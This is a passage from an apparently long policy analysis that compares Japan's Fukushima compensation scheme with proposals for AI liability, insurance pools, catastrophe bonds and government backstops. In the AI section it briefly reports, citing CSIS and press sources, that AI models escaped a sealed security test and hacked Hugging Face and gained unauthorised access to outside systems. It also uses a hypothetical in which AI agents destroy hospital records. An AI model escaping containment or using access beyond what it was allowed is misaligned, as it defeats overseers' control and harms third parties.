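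The additional payments that the committee approved in 2022 differed greatly by area. In its paper, METI expected about 180,000 people from the evacuation areas to receive between ¥500,000 and ¥2.8 million each. The 1.17 million people in the surrounding area, where evacuation was voluntary, would get ¥80,000 each, and 130,000 people further out would get ¥60,000. People living just inside and just outside the evacuation areas might have had similar exposure to radiation but received sums that differed by a factor of six or more.

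Any scheme that pays standard amounts has to draw lines between claimants. Evacuation orders were a reasonable starting point because they forced people to leave, but officials set their boundaries to protect people in an emergency, so they were a much cruder guide to what each person had lost.

Victims of the tsunami itself fared worse than either group. METI put the average cost of replacing an evacuee's home at about ¥56 million. A family whose house the tsunami destroyed had no claim against TEPCO. Apart from any insurance, it could get at most ¥3 million from the government's main grant for rebuilding a home.

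### What the courts changed

More than thirty groups of victims sued. The Supreme Court made the first awards final in spring 2022, eleven years after the accident. The Sun Malaysia's *Japan's top court orders damages for Fukushima victims in landmark decision* reports that about 3,700 people in three cases received ¥1.4 billion, an average of ¥380,000 each.

These awards went beyond the guidelines, so in December 2022 the committee widened the compensation for mental distress. TEPCO estimated that 1.48 million people would receive another ¥385 billion, about 275 times what the court had awarded. By March 2026 it had paid 1.37 million of them. It had been unable to send forms to about 60,000 others, mostly because it did not know where they lived.

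Court rulings therefore mattered to many people who had not sued, but those people had to wait more than a decade. Cases are still going on. In September 2026 an Osaka court awarded about ¥90 million to 103 of 221 plaintiffs, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026). In October a high court in Sendai also ruled against TEPCO. Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026) adds that more than 22,600 people were still displaced in May 2026.

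Shareholders also sued TEPCO's former executives for failing to prepare for a tsunami. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four of them to pay the company ¥13.3 trillion, far more than they could pay. An appeal court reversed the decision in 2025.

### Whether the state was liable too

Many victims also sued the government, arguing that its nuclear regulator should have made TEPCO prepare for a large tsunami after the official earthquake forecast of 2002. Lower courts reached conflicting decisions on this.

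The Supreme Court ruled for the government in June 2022. The majority reasoned that if the regulator had acted, TEPCO would probably have built a sea wall designed for the tsunami it had calculated in 2008. The real tsunami was larger and came from a wider range of directions, so it would probably have flooded the plant anyway. One of the four judges dissented, arguing that the regulator could also have required watertight doors and rooms to protect the emergency power supply.

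The dissent has a point. A sea wall is an all-or-nothing defence, but a sealed generator room might have kept working even if the wall failed. The majority's approach also makes it hard to hold any regulator responsible for an extreme disaster, because the state can argue that a modest precaution would not have been enough.

The ruling is consistent with Edano's 2011 decision, because a tsunami can be foreseeable enough to deny the operator an exemption and still be too big for the defences a regulator would have ordered. But together the two decisions put all the legal responsibility on TEPCO, while the state provided nearly all the money.

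Lower courts have followed the Supreme Court. In August 2026 a group of 176 evacuees settled with TEPCO and dropped their claims against the government. The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026) links their decision to the Supreme Court's ruling. TEPCO apologised and paid an undisclosed sum. The group's leader, quoted in the article, called the sum far from enough and said they had accepted it because they were exhausted.

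### Did unlimited liability work?

Fukushima can be read as showing that an operator can be made to pay for damage far beyond its insurance. TEPCO has paid out nearly a hundred times its compulsory cover, continues to pay as courts and officials recognise new losses, and will be paying for decades. No judge has had to divide a fixed fund among the victims. Shareholders lost most of their money, as shares that traded above ¥2,000 just before the accident are now worth less than a third of that.

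The other reading is that unlimited liability turned into a public rescue. TEPCO's net worth a year before the accident was about ¥2.5 trillion, roughly a fifth of what it has since paid in compensation, so it could not have met the claims itself. NDF now holds more than half of TEPCO's votes. The Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF), an industry group, calls the result "effective nationalization". The rescue also protected TEPCO's lenders, who would have lost money in a bankruptcy, and kept its shareholders from losing everything.

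The second reading describes the financing better. Even if TEPCO meets every target, its contributions and the profit on its shares will repay only 59 percent of the ¥15.4 trillion. If neither the special contribution nor the share price improves, they will repay 43 percent. Taxpayers pay the interest in both cases.

Supporters of the rescue can argue that bankruptcy would have been worse for victims, because TEPCO's bondholders had a legal right to be paid before them. Somebody also still had to supply Tokyo with electricity and keep the wrecked reactors cool. These are good reasons for the state to have stepped in, but weaker reasons for sparing the lenders, since the government could have paid victims directly and made the banks and bondholders accept a loss.

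Unlimited liability gave the state a legal basis for charging TEPCO year after year, which a cap of ¥120 billion would have removed. But the money reached victims because the state could borrow. They could have received just as much under a liability cap if the state had firmly promised to cover damage above it.

The threat of unlimited liability also did not make TEPCO act on its 2008 tsunami calculation. This is only one case, and nobody knows how many precautions the same threat has prompted at other plants. But it fits the earlier point that damages a company could never pay give it little extra reason to be careful.

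The scheme also had advantages that another country or industry might lack. TEPCO supplies the Tokyo region and cannot move its power lines abroad, so the state could count on collecting from its income for decades. The other operators were regulated companies that could pass most of their contribution on to customers. And for thirteen years the state could borrow at interest rates near zero.

### What Japan has changed since

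After the accident, the power industry asked for a limit on its liability, with the state responsible for anything above it. JAIF reports that the proposal failed because people living near reactors and the wider public would not have accepted an operator that was only partly responsible.

Parliament's 2018 amendments to the compensation law were modest. Operators must now publish a plan for handling claims, and the government can lend them money for early payments to victims. People who use the dispute resolution centre also have more protection against missing the deadline to sue. Parliament left liability unlimited and the compulsory cover at ¥120 billion, although it knew by then that one accident could cost a hundred times as much. Japan had also joined the Convention on Supplementary Compensation in 2015, whose international fund would add a few hundred million dollars at most.

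The larger changes are at TEPCO, which has spent more cash than it has earned every year since fiscal 2018, according to the recovery plan of January 2026. The company aimed to set aside ¥500 billion a year for compensation and decommissioning but averaged ¥427 billion from fiscal 2017 to fiscal 2024. Restarting two reactors at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant would not be enough to repair its finances, so under the plan it is inviting outside investors into the business. *TEPCO May Give Outside Firms Majority Stake in Nonnuclear Biz* (Nippon.com, December 2026) reported that they might get control of everything except the nuclear operations. New owners could make those businesses more profitable, which would help the state recover its money, but they would also want a share of the profits that now go to Fukushima.

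The 2011 law lets NDF support any nuclear operator after an accident, so the next company would not have to wait months for Parliament to create a scheme. But NDF would have little money available, because the contributions that all operators pay are committed to repaying the cost of Fukushima until at least 2050. After another accident, the state would have to start by borrowing again.

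## Who would pay for an AI catastrophe today

After Fukushima, Japanese law at least settled which company had to compensate victims. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a comparable law for AI disasters, so victims would depend on ordinary insurance and lawsuits, and on any aid the government chose to give.

Suppose a flaw in a widely used AI model causes agents running on it to destroy records at thousands of hospitals and businesses. (An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks on its own.) The damage comes to $50 billion:

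- The hospitals and businesses that used the model lose $30 billion.
- Their suppliers and customers, who did not use it, lose $15 billion.
- Patients who get the wrong treatment suffer $5 billion of injuries.

Nothing on this scale has happened, but AI models have already broken into other companies' systems. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped from a sealed security test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI software. Anthropic has also disclosed that its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

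### What insurance would pay

The developer's own insurance would cover little of the loss. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in October 2025, which would pay at most 0.6 percent of the loss. An executive at Aon, the broker that arranged the cover, said insurers did not yet have enough capacity for companies that build frontier models. Developers' policies may also exclude the disaster. Trout expects existing policies to exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure.

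OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, insurers that a company owns and funds to cover its own risks. A captive can set money aside for claims and buy some reinsurance. But if a developer moves $2 billion into its own captive, the total money available to victims stays the same.

The businesses that used the model would claim on their own insurance policies. Most of these policies predate AI agents and do not mention AI, so they may cover it by default. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and many are trying to end it. A standard exclusion for generative AI became available for American general liability policies in January 2026, and more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions that year. In April, *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of large insurers' requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to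 exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an allegation alone could be enough to remove cover for a claim.

However, insurers don't have to use an exclusion that has been approved. AIG said it had no plans to use the one it had requested, so less cover has disappeared so far than the approvals suggest.

A few specialist insurers sell AI cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), a survey of the market, lists Armilla, which raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which offers up to $50 million. A thousand companies with $50 million policies would have enough cover for the whole disaster only on paper, because insurers expect few customers to claim in any year and in this case one flaw would bring a thousand claims at once. The nuclear pools had the same problem with houses near a reactor, but the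 AI customers affected could be anywhere in the world.

Abraham and Sharkey are more optimistic. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they predict that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that silent cover already exists and expect explicit AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did, from almost nothing to a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They also want courts to consider each kind of AI liability separately, because a shortage of cover for one kind need not affect the others.

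An October 2025 analysis by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, gives them some support. It compared 14 AI risks with eight types of corporate policy and found that insurers excluded 90 of the 112 combinations. Some exclusions are unsurprising, since nobody expects an employment policy to cover patent infringement, and ordinary liability policies still covered injuries and damage to physical property. The injured patients' claims in the example might therefore be insured. Cover for the destroyed records is less certain, because standard liability policies generally do not treat data as physical property, so businesses would need cyber cover.

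Abraham and Sharkey's prediction is persuasive for everyday losses but much less so for a catastrophe. Cyber insurance took about two decades to reach $16.6 billion a year, and even if that is all premium income, a $50 billion loss would use up three years of it.

The insurance industry as a whole could afford the loss. Trout puts the capital behind American property and liability insurance at about $1.1 trillion. The wording of thousands of policies would determine how much of it victims could reach. Courts tend to interpret ambiguous policies in the customer's favour, which helps victims when a policy doesn't mention AI but also gives insurers another reason to write clear exclusions.

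### What a developer could pay from its own money

Trout thought in 2025 that Anthropic might survive a $20 billion claim only by raising more money. The company is now in a far stronger position. At the end of September 2026, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Only two companies other than banks, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had held more cash in June (Williams 2026, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*).

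Anthropic could probably pay $50 billion if a court ordered it to tomorrow. But a court would take years to reach a judgment, and nothing requires the company to keep the money until then.

Most of Anthropic's money came from investors, who expect the company to spend it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its income does not add much, since it took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and spent $17.5 billion, partly because it rented $5 billion of computing power on expensive short-term contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

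Anthropic has also promised to spend $895.4 billion over the next two decades, nearly all of it on computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion falls due within a year and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Some contracts require payment even if Anthropic does not use the computers.

If the disaster halved Anthropic's revenue to $34 billion a year, its commitments would exceed its revenue by about $36 billion in the first year. From then through 2030, the commitments average $116 billion a year, $82 billion more than the reduced revenue. The $146.6 billion would run out in less than two and a half years, quite possibly before a court had awarded victims anything. Anthropic could delay this by cancelling contracts, since $213.8 billion of the commitments either carry termination rights or depend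 on unmet conditions. But the money could also run out sooner, because the calculation leaves out salaries and banks might withdraw the unused credit.

In a bankruptcy, suppliers with broken contracts would compete with victims for the remaining assets. If $60 billion were left, victims claimed $50 billion, suppliers claimed $150 billion, and the claims ranked equally, each group would get 30 cents on the dollar, and victims would collect $15 billion.

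A high market value does not solve this problem. Press reports before Anthropic's planned share sale said the company was aiming for a value of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. At $1.5 trillion, it could raise $50 billion by selling new shares worth about 3 percent of the company. But that price reflects the profits investors expect, and a disaster could suddenly destroy those expectations. If the business were then worth $40 billion, nobody would invest $50 billion in it to pay the victims. Existing shareholders would not have to contribute either, because they can lose only what they have already invested.

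Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are more likely to be able to compensate victims, because they have large businesses that would keep earning money after an AI disaster. A company like Cohere, whose revenue was running at about $100 million a year in 2025, could pay far less. Victims of the same $50 billion loss might therefore recover all of it or almost none, depending on whose model caused it, and the patients in the example did not choose the model.

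### What victims could claim

Each group of victims would also face a different legal obstacle in the United States:

| Who suffers the loss | Amount | Main obstacle to collecting from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses that used the model | $30 billion | Contracts limit what the developer owes them |
| Businesses that did not use it | $15 billion | Courts often reject strangers' claims for purely financial losses |
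| Injured patients | $5 billion | They usually have to prove carelessness or a defect |

OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and other developers use similar terms. A hospital group that pays $2 million a year and loses $100 million could claim at most $2 million. Developers protect customers more fully against copyright claims, but not against claims for injuries or cyberattacks.

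The hospital might also have to compensate its patients. This resembles nuclear channelling, with the hospital as the reactor owner and the developer as the protected supplier. But a reactor owner must carry $500 million of insurance and can draw on the rest of the industry's money, while the hospital's only insurance may exclude AI.

Patients have no contract with the developer, so the limit does not bind them. They would still have to show that the developer had a duty to protect them, that it was careless, and that its carelessness rather than the hospital's caused their injury. Few precedents address any of these points. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, quotes a researcher who says it is unsettled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm and whether users share responsibility for the instructions they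 give.

Hugging Face was in a similar position after OpenAI's models broke in. It had no contract with OpenAI to enforce, so it asked for a full record of what the models had done and $100 million of computing power to improve defences across the field. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS described the dispute.

The Trump administration has made this unsettled law central to its AI policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI chief David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. They may be right when the developer can pay and the victim can prove the case, but the policy provides no money otherwise.

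California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large frontier AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The states can fine developers that disobey, but the laws do not create a compensation fund or require insurance. They may still help victims indirectly, because a developer that ignored its own published precautions would find it harder to argue that it had been careful.

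### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products sold from December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even without proof of carelessness. If a case is too technical for victims to prove fully, courts may presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

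The directive would help the patients in the example if they lived in Europe, but hardly anyone else. It covers people rather than companies, and only for injuries, damage to private property and loss of data that they did not use for work. It would not cover the $45 billion of business losses. Manufacturers can also usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence may help developers who do not fully understand how their models work.

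The 1985 directive led to few successful claims. Andrea Bertolini, a law professor in Pisa, argues that the new version keeps the limitations that made the old one ineffective. The European Commission also planned a second directive to make it easier to sue over carelessness involving AI, but formally withdrew it in 2025. Neither the new version nor the withdrawn directive required developers to hold insurance.

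### Three proposals for changing liability

OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected developers from liability for the largest disasters if they had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It would have applied when a frontier model caused the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or more than $1 billion of property damage, including when someone used the model to make a biological or nuclear weapon.

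OpenAI said the Illinois bill's approach would reduce serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic, a competitor, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Legal experts interviewed in April for *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) said the bill was unlikely to pass. One of them, Anat Lior of Drexel University, said that the law on highly dangerous activities typically ignores a company's state of mind, so requiring proof of recklessness set the bar very low for developers.

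The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, takes nearly the opposite approach in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill that legislators can adopt. The bill starts from similar thresholds, including 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, but would make developers strictly liable for all of the harm once it reaches that size. If one company trained the model and another modified it, victims could collect full damages from whichever could pay. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

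| | Price-Anderson Act | Illinois SB 3444 | Future of Life Institute's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company is liable for a disaster | Whether or not it was careless | Only if it loses its protection, for instance by acting recklessly | Whether or not it was careless |
| Most it might owe | A share of the industry's $16.3 billion | Nothing while protected | No maximum |
| Compulsory insurance | $500 million per site | None | None |

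Price-Anderson caps nuclear liability but gives victims strict liability and the industry's shared cover in return. SB 3444 would have taken away victims' claims against a merely careless developer in exchange for a published safety plan. Because the bill's protection would have applied only above a damage threshold, a careless developer could have owed $900 million for an accident that caused $900 million in damage, but nothing for one that caused $50 billion.

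In 1957, defenders of a liability cap could argue that companies were refusing to build reactors without protection. That argument is weak for AI because developers are committing hundreds of billions of dollars without such protection, although it could strengthen if a first large court judgment frightened investors.

The Future of Life Institute's bill gives victims much stronger claims, but without compulsory insurance their compensation would still depend on the developer's finances. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it could also miss dangerous models as companies learn to train them with less computation.

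Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could also leave potential victims worse off if it raised their cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety was worth. This could happen if developers passed on the cost of expensive liability cover to customers who already had cheaper health insurance. The objection is stronger for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes, whose victims may never have used the product and may have no other insurance that would pay.

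A third proposal focuses on lawsuits by outsiders, such as the patients in the example. In October 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, released a draft of the CLAIM Act (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The bill would clarify developers' liability for harm done by their agents and make it easier for third parties to sue. An easier lawsuit would not help the patients if the developer had run out of money.

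### Why people expect a public rescue

If insurance and the developer together paid $15 billion, hospitals, businesses and patients would bear the remaining $35 billion. The government would then face strong pressure to help, as Japan's did. Governments have also stepped in when insurers withdrew. Britain helped set up Pool Re, a terrorism insurance pool, in 1993 after IRA bombings in London. Congress created a federal backstop for terrorism insurance in 2002, after the September 11 attacks.

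A frontier developer might get help along with its victims. If hospitals and government agencies relied on its models, switching them off could cause further damage. Its failure would also hurt its suppliers. Anthropic's suppliers include Amazon, Google and Broadcom, which are counting on its payments for years to come.

The government could help victims without saving the company. It could pay the hospitals and patients, keep essential models running and let shareholders and lenders lose their money. Public anger might make that the easier choice, and the administration's enthusiasm for liability suggests that it would at least start by asking the developer to pay. But Japan's government had similar options in 2011 and still protected TEPCO's lenders.

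Developers can benefit from an expected government rescue long before any disaster. Suppose a developer owes $100 billion and has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that would leave its lenders with nothing. The lenders would want an extra $100 million a year in interest to cover their average loss. If they thought there was an 80 percent chance that the government would repay them, they would need only $20 million. The developer would save $80 million a year, even though the government has never offered a guarantee or charged for one.

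The same expectation gives the developer less reason to be careful, an effect that Trout calls "charity hazard". The developer also has less reason to buy insurance against the worst disasters, so no insurer inspects its precautions.

Victims cannot rely on the guarantee in the same way. A hospital that lost $100 million would have to stay open while Congress decided whether to pay and whether to cover business losses. Reactor owners also benefit from an expected rescue, but they must carry insurance, accept inspections and help pay for one another's accidents. No American law requires AI developers to do any of this.

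## Proposals for an AI pool, cap and public backstop

Several writers want AI developers to take on duties like those of reactor owners, usually in exchange for a liability cap or a government guarantee. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The proposals differ in what event triggers them, who is liable, what developers pay before and after a disaster, where their liability ends and what the state gets in return for its help.

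### Capped liability with compulsory insurance

In 2024 Trout proposed making developers strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers could define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid). Because near misses count, if an AI agent broke into a power company's controls and did $5 million of damage before engineers stopped it, the developer would owe the $5 million even if it had been careful.

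Under this plan, the developer alone would be liable and would have to carry insurance. It could still argue that a victim had wrongfully caused the event or failed to limit the damage. Its liability would be capped well above what it could pay from its own assets. Other developers would owe nothing after an event, and the state would be responsible for disasters too large to insure.

One of Trout's reasons for compulsory insurance is the winner's curse. Suppose ten companies each estimate how dangerous a new kind of model would be. The company with the lowest estimate will probably build fastest and may win the market, so the leading developer may be the one that most underestimates the risk. Compulsory insurance would make that developer pay a premium based on an insurer's estimate of the risk instead of its own.

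The cap would be hard to set for the richest companies. For a company with $400 billion of net assets, a cap above what it could pay would be far higher than the roughly $200 billion at which Trout thinks raising the cap stops making developers more careful. Insurers could also cover only a small part of its liability. The plan suits a start-up worth $10 billion much better, because adding the $20 billion that Trout thinks insurers could provide would triple the money available to victims.

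### The government as a paid insurer

For disasters beyond the reach of private insurance, Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposed a compulsory government programme:

1. An agency estimates how much harm various disasters would do.
2. Each year it surveys experts, including the developers, on how likely a model of a given size is to cause each disaster.
3. It uses the answers to set a scale of fees.
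4. Developers pay a fee for every training run above a certain size, and the government indemnifies them.
5. The government spends the fees on public programmes such as AI safety research.

If the experts gave a training run a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs the government $100 billion, the fee would be $10 million. The nuclear indemnity fee, by contrast, depended only on a reactor's output, so an owner could not lower it by running the reactor more carefully.

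Experts might not answer honestly, especially those who work for developers, so Trout would pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. If 40 percent of experts call a risk high when they expected only 20 percent to, that answer earns a bonus. In theory, an expert who expects most others to be honest does best by being honest too. The agency could also ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

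The method can reward honesty, but if most experts overlook a danger, the fee will still be too low. Nuclear experts disagreed widely even about a technology they understood fairly well. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that insurers in the 1970s expected a serious incident every 400 reactor-years, while a government study expected one every 20,000. A fee based on the insurers' estimate would be 50 times one based on the government's. Trout considers the insurers' figure remarkably accurate, but if only a meltdown counts as serious, the United States had one in about 4,000 reactor-years, so the insurers' estimate was ten times too high and the government's five times too low.

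The research money would follow a formula that favours projects with many supporters. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, the government would add $12 million, but it would add nothing if one developer gave the full $4 million. The formula is meant to direct public money towards research that helps the whole industry.

### Layers of private and public money

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) illustrates the danger of a flaw that hits all of an insurer's customers at once with a hypothetical insurer that covers a million businesses. Each year there is a 1 percent chance of a shared failure that costs each business $50,000. The insurer's losses would average $500 million a year, but a failure would cost it $50 billion in a single year. The paper therefore recommends private insurance for ordinary harms and a pool or public fund for shared failures.

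*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) outlines a fuller set of layers. Private insurers would pay first, and the government would cover losses too large for private markets. Between those two layers, developers could own a mutual insurer, sell catastrophe bonds and pay part of what a bankrupt competitor owed. The paper favours strict liability for certain catastrophes but leaves the cap and the size of each layer open. According to the paper, losses in the low tens of billions of dollars would probably strain private markets but not exceed what they can pay.

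Four of the 37 authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would gain from a larger market for AI insurance. Others work for insurers, the broker Aon, and the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, which would benefit from a public guarantee. The listed authors do not necessarily agree with every claim.

The mutual is the part its supporters have developed furthest. Each developer would pay premiums based on its risk and level of activity. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) expects the mutual to enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Dattani also works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. If developers refused to form a mutual, Trout suggests the government could require catastrophe cover and push insurers to provide it through a joint company. If neither arrangement existed, Trout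 expects the largest developers to insure themselves through captives and smaller ones to go uninsured or pay very high premiums.

In return for its guarantee, the government could charge premiums and demand better security and more disclosure. Trout and colleagues add that the government could give insurers summary results from classified tests of dangerous AI abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Private testers could not produce those results.

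Gregory Allen's report for CSIS recommends a similar backstop but would have Congress prepare it in stages. The government would first collect data on AI incidents, because without it Congress would be guessing at the size of each layer. Allen mentions about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions, with federal money above both. He attributes these figures to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which calls the proportions in its diagram illustrative.

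Allen wants the law to define the trigger precisely, by specifying a type of model failure, a minimum total loss and an official who certifies that both conditions are met. Without a precise definition, disputes over coverage can last for years. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether a war exclusion applied to its loss of roughly $1.4 billion from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, and they settled only in January 2024. But a trigger that requires a model failure could exclude a disaster in which a criminal misuses a model that works as designed.

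Allen argues that the backstop would never pay out, and so would cost nothing, if private cover grows as optimists expect. It may not cost any cash, but developers would benefit from the backstop every year, as reactor owners do from theirs, and the guarantee could make them less careful. The non-profit Fathom, which funded the report, promotes independent bodies that verify AI systems. The report also recommends such bodies, so Fathom's interest is more relevant to that recommendation than to the backstop.

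Large reactors no longer have a federal indemnity under Price-Anderson, although both *Underwriting the Agent Economy* and Allen's report describe the government as its third layer. A firm government guarantee for AI would therefore go further than the American nuclear model.

In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes requiring developers to buy private insurance, with an industry pool to absorb recurring losses that are not catastrophic and federal reinsurance to cover rare disasters. Stetler expects insurance conditions to serve partly as regulation. But the plan seems to spare developers the cost of their competitors' catastrophes, which would give them less financial reason to worry about one another's worst risks.

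Henson's *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2025) also starts from Price-Anderson and adds a pricing model and public oversight. Henson considers medical tools and self-driving cars as well as catastrophes. The case for a guarantee is weaker for these tools and cars, because insurers can learn from frequent, smaller accidents and private companies can pay for them.

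### The terrorism insurance model

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) looks instead to the federal terrorism insurance programme, which requires certain insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses. After a large attack, each insurer pays a deductible based on its premiums, and the government pays most of the rest. Unless total losses are very large, the Treasury must then recover much or all of its money through a surcharge on commercial insurance.

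Suppose the deductible is 20 percent of premiums and the government pays 80 percent of claims above it. An insurer that collects $1 billion in premiums and faces $700 million in claims would pay the first $200 million and $100 million of the rest, and the government would pay the other $400 million. If lawmakers copied the terrorism programme for AI, a surcharge on a bakery's insurance might help pay for a disaster that an AI developer caused. Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence of moral hazard.

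Carpenter and colleagues mainly want to copy the terrorism programme's annual exercise. The Treasury describes an imaginary attack, and insurers must estimate what they and the government would pay. The 2026 scenario combines a plane crash on data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a cloud provider. In an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants cost more than $240 billion. The whole programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. A similar exercise for AI could help lawmakers decide how large each layer should be, but it would not measure how likely the disasters were.

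### Making competitors pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that other developers pay whatever the responsible one cannot. State guaranty associations do something similar when an insurer fails. If a disaster cost $60 billion and the responsible developer could pay $25 billion, its competitors would owe the other $35 billion. The plan requires no insurance or fund in advance, and it sets no cap.

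Ordinary law would still decide whether the developer was liable. Patients who could not prove that the developer was careless would get nothing from it or its competitors.

The responsible developer pays until its money runs out, so it has as much reason to be careful as it does now, and its competitors gain a reason to watch it. Friedman also considers having competitors pay earlier, possibly as a loan to the responsible developer, because a bankruptcy might interrupt valuable safety research or put the company's technology in less careful hands. Early payment could easily become the usual practice, because almost any leading developer could say that its research was too important to lose.

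Friedman's plan works less well as losses grow. If the same developer caused a $500 billion disaster, its competitors would owe $475 billion, which might bankrupt some of them and leave the others with even larger bills.

### Catastrophe bonds

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes that AI developers sell catastrophe bonds. A separate company would hold the investors' cash in safe assets and use it to cover the developer's losses after a defined AI disaster.

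Reti and Weil assume an average yearly loss of 2 percent of the fund. Investors would want that 2 percent plus another four to six times that amount for taking an uncertain risk, or 10 to 14 percent a year in total. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the cover could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

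At the same price, $20 billion of bonds would cost $2 billion to $2.8 billion a year. Trout and colleagues note that such bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover, and that investors would still need someone to assess the risk. An AI disaster would probably also push down AI shares, so investors would lose on both at once and might demand an even higher return.

The trigger is difficult here too:

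- A court award would be accurate but slow.
- A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of a certain amount of resources, would allow quick payment but might not match the damage.
- A total for the whole industry would avoid arguments about which company was to blame, but would weaken each company's reason to be careful.

Reti and Weil suggest setting money aside when a measurable event occurs and releasing it after a court confirms liability. They would also charge more to developers that score badly on an independent safety index. Reti runs Exona Lab, a start-up that measures AI risk and could benefit from demand for such an index.

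### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Trigger | Who is liable | Paid before a disaster | Paid afterwards by other developers | Cap | What the state gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout's liability plan | A "Critical AI Occurrence" | The developer alone | Insurance premiums | Nothing | Above the developer's assets | It gives no guarantee |
| Trout's state insurer | An uninsurable disaster | The developer alone | A fee per training run | Nothing | Left open | Fees and better risk estimates |
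| Trout and colleagues | A catastrophic AI failure | The developer, perhaps alone | Premiums and bond payments | Part of a bankrupt developer's bill | Left open | Security, disclosure and perhaps premiums |
| CSIS | A certified model failure | Left open | Premiums | A share of the industry pool | Left open | Private money pays first |
| Friedman | A developer cannot pay | Ordinary law decides | Nothing | Everything unpaid | None | It gives no guarantee |
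| Reti and Weil | An award, event or loss total | Ordinary law decides | Bond payments | Nothing | None | It gives no guarantee |

Nobody has set up any of these schemes, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* gives a reason for each. Bonds lack an agreed measure of AI damage, and a reinsurance pool would require a decision on which insurers belong in it. A government backstop could provide the most money but has the least political support, because no disaster has yet forced Congress to act.

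### A $60 billion loss

Suppose Congress adopts a simple version of the nuclear model. Each developer must carry $0.5 billion of insurance. If a disaster causes more damage than that insurance covers, six developers equally split a levy of up to $20 billion, and the federal government pays the rest.

A model failure then causes $60 billion in damage. Insurance pays $0.5 billion, and each developer owes about $3.3 billion. That leaves the state to cover $39.5 billion, or 66 percent of the loss.

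If the odds of this disaster are one in 1,000 a year, a fair fee for the guarantee is $39.5 million, or $6.6 million per developer. At the 2 percent that Reti and Weil assume for their much smaller bonds, the fee is $790 million, or about $132 million per developer. The state would have to choose a fee in that range with almost no data.

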